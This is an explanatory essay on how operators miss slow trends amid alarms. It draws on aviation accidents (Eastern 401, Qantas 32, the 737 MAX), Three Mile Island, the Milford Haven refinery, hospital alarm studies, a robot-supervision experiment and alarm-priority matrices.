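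The interviews are more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them, and Klein and colleagues present them that way. They concentrated on incidents with subtle signs, relied on people's memories, and did not count how many incidents fitted each explanation. They write that none of their cases fitted the accumulation model, although they describe one strategy, noticing several different anomalies, as consistent with it. The interviews give good reason to think that accumulation doesn't explain every case, but they can't show how often it happens.

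### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the green light that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot while they looked into the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders, and the times below come from its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

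| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | The aircraft begins to sink and loses 100 feet before the crew correct it |
| 2 min 40 s | Engine power begins to fall in steps, and an unnoticed descent follows |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime signals a 250-foot departure from the chosen altitude, and nobody comments |
| 32 s | A controller who has just seen 900 feet on the radar asks how things are going |
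| 7 s | The first officer remarks that they have done something to the altitude |

The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

This is the best-known case of a minor fault drawing attention away from a serious trend, but it is a poor example of a vivid signal capturing attention, because the sign of the fault was a light that did not come on. The crew started working on the fault because they had to know the wheel was down before they landed, and they kept at it because the light's cover had jammed and the flight engineer couldn't see the wheel in the dark.

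Low salience helps explain why the crew missed the descent. The alert system had an amber light that normally flashed for as long as the aircraft was off its altitude. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later review by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that Eastern had set the light not to work below 2,500 feet, so the chime was the only alert. A training film about the accident shows the amber light flashing, so viewers may wrongly conclude that the crew missed two warnings.

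The descent was gradual only at first. After the chime, the aircraft lost its remaining 1,750 feet in 94 seconds, an average of about 1,100 feet a minute. The altimeter must have been moving visibly by then, and a pilot watching it would have seen the problem. But the captain and first officer were working on the light, while the flight engineer and an airline maintenance specialist were trying to check the wheel from below. The captain had not told anyone to concentrate on flying the aircraft.

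The NTSB also looked for an instrument fault. The two autopilot computers needed different amounts of force to override them, so a nudge on the captain's control wheel could in theory have switched off the altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as on. Investigators decided this was not critical because they believed the first officer's autopilot was in use, in which case both panels would have been correct. They named the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments, which happened because the crew was preoccupied with the light.

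The first loss of altitude gives some support to that conclusion. The crew took about 30 seconds to recognise it, and did so after a controller asked for a turn, which required the first officer to attend to the autopilot panel. No such request came during the second descent until it was too late. This suggests the crew would have caught the second descent if something had brought them back to the panel in time.

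### Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania superficially resembles other cases in which sudden events hid a slow trend. A relief valve stuck open, and over the next 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of what the system held. The President's Commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were also where the operators couldn't see them.

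But the operators were following a trend, and it misled them. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators were carefully trained to watch the water level in this tank. A high level meant that the reactor had enough water.

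With the valve stuck open, the pressure fell. Steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. They did not recognise the mistake for more than four hours.

Physics Today reported that the level gauge was probably correct, although some people at first suspected it was faulty. A light on the panel was misleading because it showed only that the control system had signalled the relief valve to close. The alarms and the layout of the room made the operators' work harder, but the central failure was a wrong diagnosis, in which the operators treated a true reading as evidence of the opposite problem.

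Physics Today reported that the falling pressure, together with a steady coolant temperature, should have alerted the operators to the loss of water. That was much less obvious to them beforehand. According to the President's Commission, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. The analysis went to the reactor's manufacturer and to the nuclear regulator, but neither passed it on to the companies that ran the plants.

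### Milford Haven

In July 1994, a lightning strike at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven disturbed the process for hours. Liquid built up in a knock-out vessel, which removes liquid from waste gas before it reaches the flare. Several operators failed to notice, and the vessel overfilled. The resulting explosion caused about £48 million of damage.

The alarm rate in the last 11 minutes, when 275 alarms arrived at one every 2.4 seconds, was much like the rate during the rest of the morning. Human Factors 101 estimates that operators received more than one alarm every two to three seconds for several hours after the lightning strike. They had therefore been receiving well over 1,000 alarms an hour while the vessel filled.

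Nobody can read alarms at that rate, let alone investigate them, so workload explains more here than in the other two accidents. The alarm rate also makes it impossible to separate the roles of salience and recency. Most of the alarms had the same high priority and new ones kept arriving, so an operator who ignored brightness and novelty would still have missed most of them.

The operators also had bad information. The HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary by the UK safety regulator, lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Anyone who believed that reading would have had little reason to expect liquid to collect. The screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview comparing the liquid entering the unit with the liquid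 leaving it could have revealed the build-up even with the valve reading wrong.

### What hindsight adds

The knock-out vessel's level is easy to pick out of thousands of signals once we know that the vessel overflowed, but the operators did not know that it would. The radar reading of 900 feet over the Everglades also looks like an obvious emergency in hindsight. At the time, the Miami controller knew that the equipment could show false altitudes for up to three sweeps, the crew had answered the controller's question calmly, and the controller had five other flights to handle. The controller explained away a discrepancy, a pattern Klein and colleagues describe, and the explanation would have been right on most nights.

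Accident studies also leave out the crews who changed a bulb, kept an eye on the altimeter and landed safely. Without knowing how many such crews there were, nobody can use these three cases to estimate how often a small fault causes people to miss a serious trend. Only Eastern 401 is clearly an example of this, and the minor fault held that crew's attention because it required work.

### Trend graphs and overview displays

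A trend graph plots a reading over the past few minutes or hours. It shows the vessel's earlier 50 per cent beside its present 65, so the operator doesn't have to remember the first figure or notice the movement. The photograph experiment offers some indirect support. People found more colour changes when they could compare the picture before and after the change (41 per cent) than when they watched it happen (31 per cent). One volunteer in a pilot study worked this out unprompted, and started to study the picture at the beginning, then keep both eyes shut until the end.

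An operator still has to look at a graph and interpret it correctly. At Three Mile Island, a graph of the pressurizer level would have shown a clear rise and might have made the operators more confident in their mistake. A graph of pressure against temperature would have been more useful, because it could have shown that the water was close to boiling.

Overview displays keep the plant's main levels, flows and pressures on one screen that is always visible, so operators don't have to open a page to see them. The South African trial with Sasol's operators included two such displays, but it used simulated alarm floods, so it can't show whether an overview helps people notice a slow trend during an ordinary shift. Klein and colleagues thought researchers still needed to find out whether displays that organise data into patterns help or hinder people in detecting problems.

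### Alarms that sound earlier

An alarm that sounds before the value reaches the setpoint can also give a slow change a sudden onset. A rate-of-change alarm sounds when a value moves too fast. A predictive alarm extends the current trend and sounds when the value is due to reach a limit within a chosen time. The table applies both alarms to the vessel whose level rises half a percentage point a minute and which overflows at 95 per cent. It assumes that readings are perfect and that the rate alarm checks the level every ten minutes, starting when the rise begins.

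| Type of alarm | Condition | Sounds after | Level | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Level reaches 85% | 70 min | 85% | 20 min |
| Predictive | Level due to reach 85% within 30 min | 40 min | 70% | 50 min |
| Rate of change | Level up more than 3 points in 10 min | 10 min | 55% | 80 min |

The extra time comes with false alarms, because real readings fluctuate. Suppose each reading has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. When the true level is steady, the difference will exceed 3 points on about 1.7 per cent of checks. At 144 checks a day, one vessel would produce about 2.4 false alarms a day. A plant with 100 such vessels would have about 240 a day, well above the 150 or so that an operator can acceptably receive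 from all sources.

If each vessel had one dangerous rise a year, those alarms would include nearly 900 false ones for every real one. Operators would learn to dismiss them, probably including the real ones.

Comparing readings over a longer period greatly reduces false alarms. If the alarm requires a rise of more than 6 points in 20 minutes, the same rate as before, random error would produce about one false alarm every six days across all 100 vessels. The alarm for the real rise would come after 20 minutes instead of 10, still leaving 70 minutes before the overflow.

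Averaging cannot remove alarms caused by real but harmless changes. An operator who fills a vessel on purpose will set off the rate alarm unless the system is designed to account for the filling. A predictive alarm has a similar weakness because it projects the trend forward, even when the automatic controls may be about to level it off. Both kinds of alarm also depend on the sensor, so neither would have corrected the false valve reading at Milford Haven.

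Designers can reduce the trade-off with an alert that gets stronger as a problem becomes more likely, rather than simply switching on. Klein and colleagues call this promising and cite work on it by Robert Sorkin. But they suspect that people who receive a computer's assessment will be slower to see early signs than people who have to build their own. They cite experiments by Layton and colleagues in which people reviewing a computer's recommendations missed flaws in them. Guerlain and colleagues had better results when the computer commented on the person's own analysis, especially in difficult cases.

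Some remedies mainly concern how people organise their work. According to the FAA review, airlines widely adopted crew resource management after the Eastern crash. It trains crews to divide their duties and to speak up. One pilot flies and watches the instruments while another deals with the fault. The NTSB also recommended making the amber light flash at any altitude, so that a crew would have more than a half-second chime to alert them.

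An operator who works alone can't hand the vessel to someone else, but can set a time to check it again. A wildland firefighter interviewed by Klein and colleagues described setting an imaginary egg timer when things went more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions were still getting worse when the time was up. A real timer would be more reliable, because an operator who is busy with a pump may forget an imaginary one. It would add no false alarms from faulty readings, but it can only help with a trend the operator already suspects.

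## When separate systems each set their own urgency

The pump, tank and vessel in the earlier examples belong to one plant, so one team of engineers can rank their alarms. Many operators have no such ranking. A nurse may hear a ventilator from one company, an infusion pump from another and a bed alarm from a third. Each company chose its sounds without knowing what else would be in the room.

Alarms from several devices can mislead a nurse even if each company ranks its own alarms perfectly. Suppose the harm from any fault could be scored on one scale from 0 to 100, and an infusion pump's faults score between 0 and 20 while a ventilator's score between 0 and 100. Each company uses an urgent sound for the top third of its device's range and a milder sound for the middle third. A pump fault that scores 15 then gets the urgent sound, while a ventilator fault that scores 50 gets the milder one.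 A nurse who goes by the sounds will deal with the pump first, although the ventilator fault is more than three times as harmful.

Manufacturers probably also have a reason to make their alarms insistent. A hospital may blame the manufacturer for an alarm that nobody heard, but everyone in the room has to put up with an unnecessarily loud one, including anyone trying to hear a different device.

When several systems depend on the same part and it fails, each may send its own report, and the operator may mistake the reports for separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier cooling-circuit example, one alarm should raise the probability of a leak from 0.5 to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If three systems using the same sensor all raise an alarm, the probability is still 0.8, because all three alarms come from one reading. An operator who treats the alarms as independent will multiply 4 × 4 × 4, get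 odds of 64 to 1, and feel more than 98 per cent sure.

### Hospital devices

American acute wards use more than 20 types of alarm device, according to *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018). They include heart monitors, ventilators, feeding pumps, wound vacuums and call buttons. Most send their alarms independently. Some hospitals relay certain alarms to a pager, phone or hallway banner, and a few have software that partly combines messages from several devices.

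A nurse in one of these wards typically looks after five or six patients. If an alarm sounds only in a patient's room, someone has to work out which room and who is responsible, stop what they are doing, walk there, read the device and check the patient's other readings. McFarlane and colleagues estimate that five patients produce about 20 alarms an hour. If each takes a minute to check, that takes up a third of the nurse's shift. Between 80 and 99 per cent of those alarms are false or need no action.

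Alarms are much more frequent in intensive care. Li, Yue and Zou (2026), in *Alarm Management Competence in Clinical Nursing Practice*, cite a figure of about 820 a day for each adult patient, or one every 105 seconds, with peaks of up to 1,503. An acceptable load for a plant operator is about 150 a day from an entire console. The comparison is loose, because many hospital alarms clear by themselves within seconds, as the Dutch neonatal study found. But Li and colleagues also say nurses need to be able to tell an alarm's source, type and priority from its sound, and that gets harder as more devices sound together.

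### How urgent an alarm sounds

The international standard for medical alarm sounds, IEC 60601-1-8, is meant to give different devices a common set of sounds. The original sounds were short melodies that each stood for a type of problem, such as one with oxygen or ventilation, and designers varied their pitch, speed and number of repetitions. The standards committee did not test the set on real users before publishing it.

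*Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (Ferreira, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) reviews the problems with the alarm melodies. People heard almost no difference in urgency between the medium-priority and high-priority versions. The melodies were also hard to learn. When Wee and Sanderson taught them to 22 medical professionals, only one identified every sound correctly twice in a row.

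In 2020, the committee replaced the melodies with familiar sounds that suggest the problem, such as rattling pills for drug delivery and a heartbeat for the heart. People find these easier to learn and tell apart. A separate signal plays first to indicate the priority. The high-priority signal has ten short pulses in a fast, uneven rhythm, which listeners associate with urgency. The medium-priority signal has longer pulses and is an octave lower.

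Ferreira and colleagues tested single pulses from the two signals on students. In one experiment, 29 people watched a silent film and ignored the sounds in their headphones while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The sounds were steady beeps from an oxygen monitor, with a priority pulse replacing one beep in ten. The medium-priority pulse produced the larger brain responses of two kinds, one linked to automatic detection of an unexpected sound and the other to the capture of attention. In another experiment, 27 people pressed a key whenever they heard a priority sound, and they reacted faster to the medium-priority pulse than to the high-priority one.

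This is the reverse of what the designers wanted, and there are several possible reasons. The researchers had made the pulses equally loud, so the high-priority pulse had no advantage in volume. It was also shorter, lasting only 50 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the medium-priority pulse. It resembled the background more closely too, because its sound energy was centred on 1,526 hertz, close to the monitor's beep at about 1,450, while the medium-priority pulse was centred on 825. The high-priority pulse might have stood out more in a room with lower-pitched noises.

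The experiments are better evidence of whether people notice a sound than of how urgent they judge it to be. Students with no patients to worry about may also respond differently from nurses. A single pulse lacks the rhythm of the complete signal, so the results don't show that a full high-priority alarm would fare worse in a ward. They suggest that designers can't set a sound's salience in advance, because it depends partly on which other devices are beeping.

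Turning up the volume of alerts may be unnecessary. In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions* (Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues, 2025), 20 students listened for two kinds of alert in recorded truck noise. The alerts were 9 to 16 decibels quieter than the noise, but the researchers had placed them at a pitch where the noise was relatively weak. The students detected the louder alerts well, but did less well as the alerts got quieter. Adding a visual memory task did not reduce how many alerts they detected, but they did worse on the memory task.

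Cummins and colleagues also cite work by Schlesinger and others in which clinicians identified alarms just as quickly and accurately when the alarms were quieter than the background noise in the room, and did better on another listening task. A hospital might therefore be able to lower the volume of many alarms without much loss of speed or accuracy. The truck-noise approach is harder to copy because the researchers knew exactly what noise their alerts had to be heard over, while a manufacturer can't know which devices a hospital will put beside its own.

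Sounds that work well alone may also work less well together. In *The Ballad of the Bots*, Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024) used sound to tell people about radiation, heat and gas around four simulated robots in a nuclear chamber. One set of sounds used conventional changes in qualities such as pitch and loudness, and the other used everyday associations with each hazard. The conventional set was more predictable and took less mental effort, but participants' comments suggested that the everyday sounds were easier to make out when more than one source sounded at once.

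### A smartwatch for nurses

The same alarm can mean different things in different patients, so nurses can't learn everything they need to know from the sound alone. McFarlane and colleagues included an example in a simulated ward. A patient with heart failure set off seven low-blood-pressure alarms that needed no action. A patient recovering from bowel surgery set off the same alarm once, and it was an early sign of sepsis. The surgical patient's heart rate had also risen, but not enough to trigger its own alarm.

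The researchers gave nurses a smartwatch that vibrated when any of their patients' devices raised an alarm. The watch showed the patient, the room, the reason for the alarm and four current vital signs. Nurses could also silence the alarm for a few minutes or look up any patient's vital signs at other times. The watch did not filter or rank the alarms.

Sixteen nurses worked in teams of four, and each cared for five mannequins. They did one 90-minute session with the watch and one without. In each session, a nurse received five patient calls and 30 alarms, three of which were important. The median time to reach the bedside after an important alarm was 8.1 minutes without the watch and 3.3 minutes with it, a reduction of 60 per cent. McFarlane and colleagues call this 148 per cent faster because they divide the time saved by the shorter time.

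However, the benefit was uneven. Half the nurses used the watch in the first session and the other half in the second, so the published response times let readers compare nurses with and without it in each session.

| Average time to reach an important alarm | Without the watch | With the watch |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 16.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Second session | 6.7 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

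The watch seems to have helped a lot in the first session and much less in the second. The nurses may have learned their way around the ward by the second session, which also had different emergencies. One nurse without the watch in the first session took almost 40 minutes on average, which accounts for some of the difference. The study is good evidence that the watch sped nurses up, but it is uncertain by how much.

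Four of the 16 nurses were slower with the watch, including three of the four who had been fastest without it. McFarlane and colleagues suggest the watch disrupted strategies that were already working. Luck could also explain some of the difference, since each nurse had only three important alarms per session. One of these nurses had reached two of the three within 20 seconds without the watch, perhaps because they happened to be near the right beds.

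It is less clear that the watch helped nurses choose between alarms, because they also responded faster to the unimportant ones. Their median response time for those fell from 3.6 minutes to 1.6. Nurses took only two or three seconds to check an alarm on the watch, and McFarlane and colleagues think this let them pick out the ones that mattered. That is plausible, but the results would be the same if the watch simply got nurses to every bed sooner.

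The study also used a ward where alarms sounded only at the bedside as its comparison. A pager that gave just a room number might have achieved part of the improvement, so the study can't show how much the vital signs contributed. The lead author worked in Philips's patient monitoring business.

Still, the design comes close to what Woods wanted from an alarm, because the nurse learns what an interruption is about before leaving the current patient. But the nurse has to look at the watch to find out, which takes attention away from a task such as measuring out a drug.

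### Ranked alerts in the cockpit

Airliners solve part of the problem with a central alerting system, which collects reports from many systems and shows them in one place. US certification rules sort the alerts into three ranks.

| Rank | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
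| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

The ranks apply to the whole aircraft, so an engine fire outranks a minor electrical fault no matter which companies made the parts. But the crew can't tell from the ranks which alerts have the same cause. If one failure damages ten systems, the crew may get ten correctly ranked alerts and still not know what happened.

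Qantas flight 32 is an extreme example. On 4 November 2010, the Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc in one engine burst. Debris went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, which affected the hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel system and the other engines. *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official account.

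The pilots heard two bangs and saw a message that the turbine was overheating. *Fit for Purpose?* (Shorrock, 2015) quotes David Evans, a senior pilot on the flight deck, as counting 43 messages in the first 60 seconds and about ten more after that. Some of the messages contradicted each other.

The ranking was unstable at first. The procedure for an overheating turbine was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time the first officer saw a fire warning for the same engine, but it disappeared after a second or two. The display then returned to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second count.

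The captain flew the aircraft and told the first officer to work through the messages. The crew judged that the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes in a holding pattern, but the first set of procedures took about 50 minutes. They assessed the procedures as they went, and when several fuel messages appeared, they decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not trust the damaged system. They landed safely about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed and stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway.

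The messages crowded out some other information. Cabin crew could see the damaged wing and escaping fuel, but nobody on the flight deck responded when they tried to call the captain. The aircraft's ranking of alerts did not include calls from the cabin. The airline also sent a message that it was receiving reports of multiple failures, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it.

But this is weak evidence of displacement, because the second officer soon went into the cabin to look. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the fuel leak on a seat-back screen showing the tail camera's view. The second officer then saw the leak through a window and told the others.

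The flight shows that skilled people can prioritize what matters when many alerts arrive together. Shorrock credits the crew with concentrating on what still worked instead of on each new failure. Unlike the captain of the Eastern Air Lines jet, this captain immediately divided up the work. But the crew also had advantages that most crews lack. Five pilots were on the flight deck, two of them for a training check, and the aircraft could stay in the air while they read the alerts. Two pilots with little fuel might not have coped as well.

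### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crews in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes faced fewer alerts but had much less time. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how a single bad reading on each flight produced several different alerts.

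The reading came from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the Ethiopian flight the difference reached 59 degrees. The false reading had three effects:

- The captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning for a stall.
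- The speed and altitude on the left side no longer matched those on the right, and alerts reported both disagreements.
- Once the wing flaps were up, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The last of these was deadly. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots used switches on their control wheels to bring it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS paused while the flaps were out, and then this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements.

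Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In the simulator, engineers moved the tail as MCAS would, and the pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and no speed or altitude alerts appeared. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and act immediately, and it rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

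The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. US rules require alerts to be easy to understand even when several appear together. Boeing had built the whole aircraft, but it judged how pilots would respond to one system without including the alerts from the others. The result was much the same as if separate manufacturers had built the systems without knowing about each other's work.

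The NTSB's evidence doesn't show that a violently shaking column distracted the pilots in these accidents from a slowly turning wheel. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reported that the NTSB's chairman stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions. The findings also drew on preliminary accident reports.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The column shook for the entire flight. That crew also saw the speed and altitude alerts, but after several nose-down movements they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, then switched it back on to check. When the problem returned, he switched it off for good, and they flew the rest of the way using manual trim. The alerts may have delayed the crew, but did not stop them from finding the dangerous fault.

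The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The electric trim appears to have been back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the tail again. Confusing alerts may have delayed the pilots, but the aircraft was also physically hard to control.

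The NTSB compares both accidents with the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that ice had blocked the speed probes.

An FAA team had already written in 1996 that the variety of secondary alerts in some aircraft made it hard for crews to pick out the original failure.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main ones were that manufacturers should consider every alert a failure could trigger when predicting how pilots will respond, and that airliners should have diagnostic tools that show crews which action matters most. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, so it can't impose these changes. In a September 2019 letter, the NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to reply within 90 days, and HeraldNet reported that the FAA would review the recommendations as it evaluated changes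 to the MAX.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless their alerting systems separated warnings, cautions and advisories and helped crews decide what to do first. Two versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting certification when the deadline approached. Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied before the 2020 Act passed, but required safety changes to the MAX, including a way to shut off a false stall warning.

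### One person and eight robots

People who supervise several robots have a similar problem, except that many of the reports are requests for help. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested whether a computer could choose which robot a person should help next (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*).

The participants directed simulated robots through a maze to collect 22 objects in eight minutes. They could deal with only one robot at a time, whether to give it a destination, change its route or help it pick up an object. To help with a pick-up, they had to find a city on a map, which stood in for searching a video image. A yellow message appeared when a robot had no task, needed help with a pick-up or was in danger of being left behind in the last minute. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the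 end.

In a first study, 16 people each worked with two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, they tended to send too many robots into the maze and then had to rush them out at the end, often carrying nothing. They could have left some robots outside, but only three people did.

Crandall and colleagues used data from that study to build a model of the mission and search for a better plan. Each plan ranked the four situations in which a robot might need attention, with a separate ranking for each minute. Four situations can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible plans for eight minutes. The computer could not try them all, so it repeatedly combined and altered the most successful of those it had tried. The model predicted that the best plan found would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

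Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the controls, always with eight robots. In the manual version, they chose robots freely. In the guided version, the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, but participants could still choose others. In the automatic version, they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose the robot.

| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
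| Choices that matched the plan | about 50% | about 60% | over 95% |
| Who chose the robot | the person | the person, with suggestions | the computer |

Random choices would have matched the plan 30 per cent of the time. Following the plan almost perfectly did not improve scores. Average scores were slightly lower in the automatic version than in the other two, although the differences could be due to chance (p = .61).

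One reason was that people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. They already knew something about a robot's situation if they had chosen it, but when the computer chose, they had to work that out after they arrived. The model was based on the assumption that the time spent on each robot would be the same either way.

The model was also fragile. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. This change made the predicted scores inaccurate, and the researchers had to put the new search times into the model before they could test it fairly.

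Crandall and colleagues concluded that a model should guide a person's attention rather than dictate it, so that the person can compensate when the model is wrong. Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided version best, and several said it had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, mostly because they could not go to the robot they wanted, although participants reported a lower workload with it.

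The conclusion is sensible, but with only 12 participants and no significant difference between the versions, the study can't show that guidance produces better results than free choice or automatic selection. It did show that a plan that looks best in simulation can produce worse results than expected when people have to follow it. In the first study, people's own choices were also unreliable with eight robots.

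The computer could compare the robots' needs because a single score covered all of them. Each object collected added one point, and each robot left behind subtracted one. A ventilator, an infusion pump and a bed alarm have no shared score, so someone would have to decide how much each fault matters before a computer could recommend which one a nurse should deal with first.

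## Setting priorities and ordering alarms by them

In a single plant, engineers can set alarm priorities before anything goes wrong, because they control every alarm that reaches the operator. They base each alarm's priority on its consequence and the time left to act. The alarm list can then show the highest-priority alarms first instead of the newest.

### A priority matrix

City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), written for the water and sewer department of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combines the consequence and the operator's response time in a matrix. A simple invented matrix might look like this:

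| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 30 minutes to act | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: some lost production | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: damaged equipment or a spill | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: someone could be hurt | Medium | High | High |

Suppose the vessel from the earlier example, which overflows 20 minutes after its alarm sounds, holds a liquid that would damage equipment but hurt nobody. Its alarm gets medium priority. The priority would be low if the vessel held water that would run down a drain, and high if it held something flammable.

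The worst hazard isn't always the one to deal with first, because another may leave less time to act. Suppose a spill is 8 minutes away, a possible injury is two hours away, and each takes 5 minutes to prevent. An operator who starts with the spill can prevent both, but one who starts with the injury won't finish dealing with the spill until 10 minutes have passed, which is too late. The matrix gives the right order here, since it ranks the spill high and the possible injury medium.

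The matrix does not include the likelihood of the problem. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) cites Laughery and Wogalter's advice that designers rank warnings by likelihood and practicality as well as severity. Likelihood matters less for an alarm, because the abnormal condition has already occurred when the alarm sounds. But engineers still have to judge what that condition will lead to. A high liquid level might lead to a puddle or, if there is a spark nearby, a fire. An engineer who always assumes the worst will put most alarms in the bottom row of the matrix.

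The time to act also depends on how fast the engineer assumes the level will rise. The vessel takes 20 minutes to overflow if the level rises by half a percentage point a minute, but only 2 minutes if it rises by five points a minute. An engineer who plans for the faster rise will move the alarm from medium to high priority.

### When most alarms are high priority

Each of these cautious choices is reasonable by itself, but together they can produce far too many high-priority alarms. Engineers may also expect more blame for ranking an alarm too low than for ranking it too high. The recommended split is 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low priority, but the Energy Institute gives the actual split as 35, 40 and 25 per cent. It lists the same actual percentages for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, so they are probably one overall estimate rather than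 separate measurements.

Real plants also have more alarms in total, which widens the difference. At the recommended 144 alarms a day, 5 per cent is about 7 high-priority alarms. The Energy Institute's average for petrochemical plants is 1,500 alarms a day, and 35 per cent of that is 525 high-priority alarms, or one every 2.7 minutes.

In a bachelor's dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, Guy (2016) found a similar excess in plant data, with the share of high-priority alarms averaging five to six times the limit in the industry standards. Guy also warned that very frequent alarms distort such figures. A single chattering high-priority alarm can raise the share a great deal, even if engineers ranked all the others carefully.

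Engineers at the Milford Haven refinery had set 87 per cent of the alarms in its alarm system to high priority. Heinrich and colleagues mistakenly apply this figure to the alarms that went off just before the explosion.

A high-priority marker becomes less informative to the operator as more alarms carry it. Suppose 100 alarms are waiting and 5 are urgent. The engineers have marked all 5 as high priority, along with some that aren't urgent, and the operator opens the high-priority alarms in random order.

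| Alarms marked high | Chance that a high-priority alarm is urgent | Average number opened to reach the first urgent one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 35 | 14% | 6 |
| 87 | 6% | about 15 |
| No priorities at all | 5% | about 17 |

When 87 alarms are marked high, the priorities reduce the number of alarms the operator has to open by only about two. The red lines also no longer stand out, as a single one would among 99 white lines, and the 13 white lines might now attract more attention.

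The 5 per cent target doesn't have to be exact. In an experiment by Stanton et al., people looked for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, with alarms arriving every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the proportion did not. This suggests that if 8 per cent of a plant's alarms are high-priority, how fast alarms arrive matters more than getting that share down to 5 per cent. The experiment did not test shares near 35 or 87 per cent, so it doesn't show that such high shares are harmless.

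### Grouping by priority: the student study

Even when the priorities are right, designers must choose whether to list alarms by time or group them by priority. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operating companies and control-system suppliers, paid for two experiments on this at Louisiana State University (LSU). Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes both. One of its writers, Craig Harvey, supervised the first experiment, and the other, David Strobhar, was heavily involved in the consortium.

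Uhack (2010) reported the first experiment in a master's thesis, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*. Thirty-nine volunteers, mainly engineering and construction management students, ran a realistic simulation of a liquid pipeline. Each did ten scenarios, one for every combination of five alarm rates and two displays. One display listed alarms by time and showed priority by colour, and the other grouped them by priority. The researchers measured how quickly the volunteers acknowledged each alarm, how quickly they began to correct the problem, and whether they took the right action.

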